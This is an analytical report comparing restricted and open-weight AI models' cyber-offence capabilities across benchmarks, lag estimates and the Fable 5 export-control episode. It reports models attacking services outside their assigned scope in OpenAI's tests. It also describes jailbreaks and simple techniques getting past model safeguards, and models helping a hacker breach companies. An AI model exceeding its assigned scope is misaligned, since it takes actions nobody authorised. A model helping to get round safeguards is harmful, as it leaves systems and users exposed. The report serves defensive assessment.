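The strictness of the grading has a similar effect. The models identified every component that Semgrep required in only four of the 80 function-level runs, including the one in which the model called the code safe. Semgrep concluded that no model reliably reached the correct main finding, even at the function level. That is too harsh for the FreeBSD flaw, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained much of the problem in every run. AISLE would probably have counted all sixteen of those runs as successes.

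Semgrep's whole-file test also gave the model hints. Semgrep told the model in the prompt that there was a vulnerability, and someone who already knew where it was had chosen the file.

### The same file with a different scaffold

AISLE answered part of the criticism with a second experiment. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that goes through a whole codebase file by file. For each file, the first request to a cheap model produces a security briefing, and the second is used to look for flaws. Several further rounds are meant to weed out false positives, and during these the model can search the rest of the code. The models can't run anything.

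On the complete FreeBSD file, six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no flaw in the repaired version in 17 of 18. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test of the same file. GPT-OSS-20b had previously raised a false alarm every time it saw the repaired function. This time it raised none in three runs, but it missed the real flaw once. The extra rounds of checking apparently made the models more cautious about reporting flaws, real or not.

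These scores still somewhat overstate the scanner's ability. AISLE built the scanner after the flaw was public and tuned its prompts for this general class of memory errors. On the repaired file, a result counted as correct if the scanner did not report the known flaw, even if it raised false alarms about other lines.

AISLE also scanned the FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reported several bugs. A maintainer confirmed one in the same file-sharing code, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. Fort estimated that the models cost under $100 for the whole project.

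This is much better evidence than the first test, because nobody had told the models where to look. It shows that cheap public models can find real, unknown bugs in a major operating system, but not that they would have found Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw in a real search. Fort argues that the scanner treats each file separately and would flag the flaw wherever the file was. But a person would still have had to notice it among hundreds of reports, and Fort does not say whether it would have ranked among the 30 or 40 that anyone read.

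Fort also acknowledges that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of a set of flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of the others were missed by every model.

### What each test supports

| | AISLE, first test | Semgrep | AISLE, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The flawed function | The flawed file, then the function | The flawed file, then the whole kernel |
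| Hints | Context, sometimes the type of mistake | That a flaw exists | General advice on memory errors |
| Attempts | One, later three | Eight | Three on the known flaw |
| False positives | Tested afterwards | Recorded only when they displaced the right answer | Tested on the repaired file; people reviewed the top results |
| Supports | Many models can recognise the flaw once someone has isolated it | Strong models usually miss it with a plain prompt and few attempts | A good scaffold makes up for much of the difference |

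The results are compatible. Semgrep's failures do not establish that public models cannot find the flaws, because a model that would succeed in 31 percent of attempts still fails eight times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, so Semgrep copied the general method but with far fewer runs.

A larger limitation is that neither company ran Mythos Preview in its own test. With Semgrep's prompt, the restricted model might also have missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts, or it might have found it every time. The experiments therefore measure how public models performed under particular conditions, but not how far they were behind Mythos Preview.

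AISLE's strongest case comes from its work on live software rather than from these replays. The company says it has been finding flaws in such software since mid-2025, using models from several developers, and counts more than 180 externally validated CVEs in over 30 projects. Fort argues that a defender can afford to run an adequate model over every file, but has to choose where to use an excellent, expensive one. On this view, the system that directs the search and checks the results matters most. AISLE sells such a system, so it gains if customers believe they don't need a restricted model.

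Semgrep's strongest point is that recognising a known flaw is far easier than discovering it. Many vendors showed that their tools could find Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, after someone else had announced it. Such a demonstration means little unless the vendor also reports how many false positives the tool produced. Semgrep recommends having conventional software pick out suspicious code before a model examines it. The company sells code scanning, and it admits that this conclusion was "not unwelcome to Semgrep".

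Anthropic had an interest too, since it sells Mythos Preview and benefits if customers think it unique. Its strongest evidence is that the model could both find a flaw and exploit it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. AISLE ran no comparable test. It told models which defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. None proposed the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on the strongest models but says it matters less to defenders. That may be true, but Anthropic restricted the model because of what attackers could do with it.

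The dispute therefore weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found these particular flaws. It leaves the claim about exploits almost untouched.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI came to a similar view in June after collecting the public evidence, calling Mythos Preview a large improvement in exploit development and "much better than GPT-5.5". It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

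The index combines results from developers and outside groups, who used different scaffolds and numbers of attempts, and Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score on some of the benchmarks. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is therefore uncertain, as the wide interval suggests. It is more certain that the model leads, because it came out ahead on several unrelated tests.

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. It found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve, and it treated AISLE's results and the cURL maintainers' report as signs that earlier models were already good at finding such flaws.

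### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same tests

A comparison is better when one tester runs both models on the same tasks, as AISI did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On its Expert tasks, the hardest of four levels of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten.

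Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quoted a source who considered OpenAI's new model roughly on par with Mythos, and mentioned a major test in which Mythos was "narrowly ahead". But each model was ahead in one of AISI's two results, and neither gap is large enough to rank them.

For a small number of attempts, a standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ attempts, the 95 percent interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

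$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Model | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. If both models had a 25 percent chance of success on each attempt, they would get the same number of successes in only about one comparison in five, and in the rest one would look better by luck. AISI would need roughly 290 attempts with each model to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent.

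The 2.8-point difference on the Expert tasks is just as inconclusive. With 100 independent attempts per model, its standard error would be about 6.5 points.

Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons also used a checkpoint, or saved copy, of Mythos Preview from before its development was complete. That checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing members received a stronger version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. People who said in May that the two models were level had read the scores correctly, but those scores were for the earlier checkpoint.

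Even six successes in ten give an interval of 31 to 83 percent, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's. ExploitBench provides much firmer evidence, because luck can't plausibly explain Mythos Preview's 18 full successes against none for any public model. The restricted model was better at writing exploits than the public ones in the spring of 2026, although the comparison that got the most attention did not establish this.

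### GPT-6 Cyber: more skill or fewer refusals?

Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench because it was more skilled. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber by giving GPT-6 Astra further training in security work, and GPT-6 Cyber scores higher partly because it refuses less often.

OpenAI described the model as "a major leap in security research" in its launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Park (2026) combined the figures from the launch post with those in the system card in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, an analysis on the Korean PyTorch forum. "Relaxed" in the table means Astra with fewer refusals, as under Daybreak Red. The system card does not give Astra's access setting for the tests without a default score, so Park inferred it from matching figures elsewhere.

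| Test | Astra, default | Astra, relaxed | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: exploiting a known flaw | 0.0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| ExploitGym with standard defences on | – | 29.7% | 36.9% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | 0.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| SRE-Bench: analysing programs without source code | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Finding flaws in web applications | 0.0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in browser engines | – | 85.4% | 87.0% |
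| RemoteExploitBench: attacking remote applications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | – | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

OpenAI advertised a 51 percent improvement on ExploitGym, from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous restricted model, to 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber. But Astra, the newer general model, scored 42.4 percent with relaxed refusals. About 10 of the 16.4 points gained therefore came with Astra, and only about 6 came from the additional security training.

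Those 6 points are probably a real gain in skill, since the difference is about 2.6 standard errors if OpenAI ran each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once. But the gain is much smaller than the effect of access, which raises the same public model's score from 0 to 42.4 percent.

Irregular's test is the only one in the table that OpenAI did not run. Astra solved six more of its 288 challenges than GPT-6 Cyber did. That gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the test shows no clear difference between the two models. Astra had scored 38 percent on Irregular's earlier test, which used a different set of challenges. Comparing that score with GPT-6 Cyber's 31 percent on the newer test would misleadingly suggest that the restricted model was clearly weaker.

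For RemoteExploitBench, OpenAI set up applications with known flaws and asked the models to attack them over a network. GPT-6 Cyber completed all but one of the tasks. Astra refused every one, even with relaxed refusals, so its score of zero doesn't measure its skill. Judging by the other rows, it would probably have done well.

A similar gap existed one generation earlier. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the standard model.

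A company choosing a tool also has to weigh GPT-6 Cyber's higher score against its price. Park notes that each token costs twice as much as with Astra, so a test with equal dollar budgets would give Astra twice as many tokens and might narrow the gap. In OpenAI's tests without a safety prompt, the restricted model also behaved no better than the public one. GPT-6 Cyber attacked services outside its assigned scope 0.07 percent of the time, far less than GPT-5.6 Cyber's 5.51 percent, but Astra never did.

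Without its safeguards, the public model Astra could nearly match GPT-6 Cyber, but ordinary customers can't use it that way because the safeguards block most of this work. OpenAI is therefore mostly restricting permission to use an ability that Astra already has.

### Questions to ask of a claim that public models can do the same

- Did anyone run the restricted model in the same test, or does the claim compare a new experiment with an old announcement?
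- Did the public model get the whole codebase, one file or one function, and did the person who chose it already know where the flaw was?
- Did the prompt reveal that there was a flaw, or what kind?
- Did both models have the same tools, the same budget and the same number of attempts?
- Which version of each model did the tester use, which safeguards were on, and did refusals count as failures?
- How often did the model report a flaw in safe code, and who sorted the real reports from the false ones?
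- Did the model produce a working exploit, or only describe the flaw?
- Would the gap, or the lack of one, survive another ten runs?
- What does the tester sell?

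## Measuring how far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models need a separate comparison because nobody can monitor their users or recall the models after release. Once an open-weight model performs as well as a restricted one, anyone can use that capability without applying for access. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag in months, which depends heavily on the tests they use and the dates they compare.

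### From a match to a number of months

To calculate a lag, a researcher finds the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests, then subtracts its release date from that of the open-weight model. If $F(t)$ is the best score any closed model had reached by date $t$, and an open-weight model released on date $t_o$ scores $s$, the lag is

$$L = t_o - \min\{\,t : F(t) \ge s\,\}$$

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short hacking exercises run by AISI, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier, in November 2025.

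The formula is sensitive to small differences in performance because leading closed models improve in jumps. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly better than Opus 4.6, the earliest closed model to match it would have been Mythos Preview, from April, and the lag would have dropped from four months to two. AISI avoids this by looking for a model with comparable performance instead of an exact match, which is reasonable but leaves some room for judgement.

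The release date of an open-weight model can also be unclear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after releasing the model. The date the weights are published is the better one for judging misuse, because until then the developer can still monitor users and withdraw the model.

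### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models it thought most likely to lead the open-weight field in cyber ability when they came out. It gave each model 70 short exercises, with five attempts at each exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI classed 18 of the exercises as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in security, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

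| | Short exercises | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: 4 months | Level with Opus 4.5: just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5: 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5: more than 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, which leaves out the bottom right-hand cell of the table, for V4-Pro on the network. Sonnet 4.5 got further there than V4-Pro, although it came out seven months earlier and was not among the strongest closed models in cybersecurity even then. Leaving that cell out is defensible if the question is how far the best open-weight model trails, because GLM-5.2 did clearly better than V4-Pro on the network.

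The four-month figure is fairly solid. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 exercises and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than exercises. GLM-5.2 progressed much as Opus 4.6 did up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. A better scaffold might fix the second problem within weeks. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

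AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

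A hospital can use this kind of lag to see how long the abilities of Opus 4.6 stayed out of open-weight models, but not to predict how long those of Mythos Preview will stay out. AISI said that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight developers would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### What the attempts cost

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On exercises that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

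If a cheap model can do a job at least occasionally, the lag understates how attractive it is to an attacker, who can keep retrying. Retrying doesn't help if the model never gets past a particular step, so thousands of runs with V4-Pro might all end at the same point in the network.

### Epoch AI's index

The index that Epoch AI used to assess Mythos Preview can also show how far an open-weight model trails. It accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that were tested on different sets of benchmarks. The original June version included AISI's exercises and networks among its benchmarks, so the two organisations' estimates are not fully independent.

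Epoch AI treats 65 percent as the highest achievable score on ExploitGym, because the benchmark's developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow a full exploit. Without such adjustments, the best closed models' lead would look smaller than it is.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used the index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

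| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Leading closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between a closed model from March and two from April. It was released in August, only four to six months after them. The published figure of six to seven months makes sense if Epoch AI counted back from October, and Mantell and Stewart do say GLM-5.3 is where the closed models were six to seven months "ago". A lag counted that way grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, whereas AISI's figure is fixed at release.

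Much of the apparent difference between "four to seven" and "six to seven" therefore comes from timing. The methods could still give different results for other reasons. AISI ran every model itself, whereas Epoch AI combines results from many testers who used different scaffolds, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The index also emphasises exploit development, so a model that is good at short exercises but poor at exploits will look closer to the frontier in AISI's study than on the index.

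A developer can make the gap look smaller still by choosing a favourable test. Z.ai advertised that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 from June. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym practically saturated for the best models, so a lead there is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

Open-weight models tend to trail by less in general ability than in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Someone who applies either figure to cybersecurity will probably expect dangerous abilities to spread sooner than they do.

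### Kimi K3: a match on one measure and none on another

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American average in the first row comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

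| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to full code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards stayed on but did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

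The lag depends on the measure. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, a little over three months later. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of 2 to 40 percent. On the benchmark for full exploits, Mythos Preview had produced 18 in the spring and Kimi K3 produced none, so nobody could yet calculate a lag.

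The Decoder suggested that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, could explain the pattern. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would include few responses to such requests, and a model trained on it might do well on ordinary tests without learning to write exploits. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and even if it is right, the effect may not last. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require another model's answers.

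GLM-5.3 also did better than earlier open-weight models on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading closed models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the restricted Mythos 5

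On 8 December 2026 an open-weight model performed about as well as a restricted one in a government test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reported that both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi did not refuse anything.

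One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with patched machines that run antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that both can sometimes complete the attack, which matters more than the ranking to a company with a similar network.

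Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker with this success rate would spend roughly $140 per network breached.

Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had completed with its safeguards off. AISI also notes that Mythos 5 represents the frontier of closed models in June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. The headline that an open-weight model "matches Mythos" is accurate for that version on those networks, but it does not mean the gap has closed.

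Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were published on 4 November, 148 days (just under five months) after Mythos 5 was released on 9 June. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while openly available models had become more capable.

### Why a lag does not measure danger

The threat from open-weight models can grow rapidly even if their lag stays constant. Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, and open-weight models stay six months behind. Open-weight models can then complete tasks $2^{-6/4.7}$, or 41 percent, as long as those the closed models can. If the closed models go from one-hour tasks to six-hour tasks in a year, the open-weight models go from 25 minutes to almost two and a half hours. An attacker who needs a model that can complete two-hour tasks could then use an open-weight one, even though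 the lag is still six months.

Attackers may also need far less capability than frontier models have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix in a program's source code and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read its fixes before they ship. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to read files from their computer. The fastest success took 12 hours, each cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

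Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had placed this same model six to seven months behind. That lag did not protect Firefox users, because GLM-5.3 was already good enough for that job.

Despite the $1,000 price, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the first exploit would cost a newcomer much more than the sixth. They spent about the same on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. The exploits for the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

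A developer can also reduce what an open-weight model knows about attacks before releasing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor scored 33 percent. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model.

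Removing material before training leaves a user less ability to recover than teaching a model to refuse, because stripping out the refusals brings the full ability back. Someone with the weights, money and suitable data could still train the model further. AISI also found the model comparable to Mythos 5 even after Moonshot had weakened it, so the measure did not keep it below the level of a restricted model.

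Safeguards can matter more than either the lag or the score, because an attacker may well prefer a model that is half a year behind but complies with harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The team works at Anthropic, which benefits from the contrast, but the British and American institutes had found much the same lack of resistance in Kimi K3.

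Saxe takes this argument furthest in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe thinks most criminal groups do not have a single bottleneck that a brilliant exploit writer would remove. They would gain more from a moderately capable assistant that helps with many stages of an attack and runs where no company can monitor it. If Saxe is right, the dangerous moment came with a model that AISI placed four to seven months behind.

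### What a few months are worth

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Uren argues that governments should instead prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and focus on securing systems. Uren's best example is a lone, rather careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Uren thinks a current open-weight model could do the same work.

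The example supports the claim that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. It is much weaker evidence about restricted models, which stood out for their ability to write difficult exploits. Uren concedes that Kimi 2.5, the open-weight model with an independent evaluation, was not as good at finding and exploiting flaws as the closed models of its time. A month after the article appeared, Kimi K3 still could not produce a full exploit for any of 41 flaws. The forecast was largely right by the end of the year, but in June the restriction was still keeping some capability from attackers.

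Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the head start as shrinking even sooner. It was published within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, when GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. However, GPT-5.5 had safeguards and its developer could ban users, so how much of the head start it removed depends on how well those safeguards held.

The gap is longer when measured to open-weight models. Mythos Preview went to its first users on 7 April, and Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, released in August, the first open-weight model with comparable strengths. Measured to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap is almost seven months. The restriction can have delayed attackers by at most that long, because a public version of Mythos Preview would also have had safeguards, which would have stopped some of them.

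Whether five or seven months is enough depends on how long defenders need. Suppose the firm behind the clinics' booking program waits a month for access to a restricted model, spends a month searching its code, and takes two more to write and test the fixes. The clinics then need two months to install them, which brings the total to six. The last clinic would be safe a month before attackers get a comparable model if the lag is seven months, but exposed for two months if the lag is four.

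The restriction has had mixed results so far. Fasano and colleagues credit it with letting trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. But by 2 November, two days before Moonshot published its weights, maintainers had fixed only 629 of the more than 5,000 flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Glasswing members may have repaired many more in their own products.

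Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and little seemed to have changed. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. Lambert also observed that an exploit is only one step towards harm. Someone using the Firefox attack, for instance, still has to get people to visit the page.

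That last point is sound, but the comparison with April is unsound because defenders fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone between April and August, many with the restricted model's help. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release therefore cannot show what would have happened if attackers had received such a model before those repairs. Victims may also take longer than a month to discover intrusions, or never report them.

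The case for a delay is therefore stronger than "unwinnable" implies, if defenders get access early and can ship their fixes. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues doubt that even weekly updates are fast enough, because their exploits took less than two days. They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users.

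## The suspension of Fable 5: a severity claim checked against public models

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to switch it off for everyone. Officials were reacting to news that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that public models could already do what the researchers had shown. The comparison was sound but covered only the results in Amazon's report, and officials were worried about what else the model could do.

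### From release to restoration

The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. After they bypassed the safeguard, the model identified some vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced a demonstration exploit. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern, not just Anthropic's.

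| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department places both models under export controls; Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | The department allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
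| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic had little time to object. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at the company who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter arrived that afternoon, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

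*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again several days before Fable 5 returned. This order suggests that officials were mainly worried about who could access the underlying model. If the bypass had been their only concern, restoring Mythos 5 first would have been strange, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on that model.

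The letter itself cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted an unnamed source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

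### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks said a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon would not be serious.

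That argument depends on how much cyber capability the bypass unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which relied heavily on administration officials, described a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic denied this, and nobody has published evidence for it.

An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger comes from the strength of the model behind the safeguards, so it matters little that a weaker model can find the same flaws.

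Officials also applied this concern to OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the company was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Anthropic's reply, and the complaint that it was slow

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. It called the bypass narrow, meaning that the bypass released one kind of behaviour and left the rest of the safeguards intact. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a *universal* jailbreak, which would release a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

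Amodei had made the same distinction by phone that day, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. It did not persuade the officials. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* says they felt Amazon's findings were proof enough, and quotes one who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included a demand to take Fable 5 down but no details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

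Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, so it is hard to say who behaved unreasonably. The accounts do agree that Anthropic called the bypass minor and did not withdraw the model voluntarily. The lack of detail in the call only partly excuses this, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding. But Anthropic may not have known at first that the government meant this finding. Its statement that evening said only that it believed so.

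### The security experts

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked the government to lift the controls in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They objected mainly that the order took the best tools away from defenders while foreign models kept improving. According to Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, they also argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

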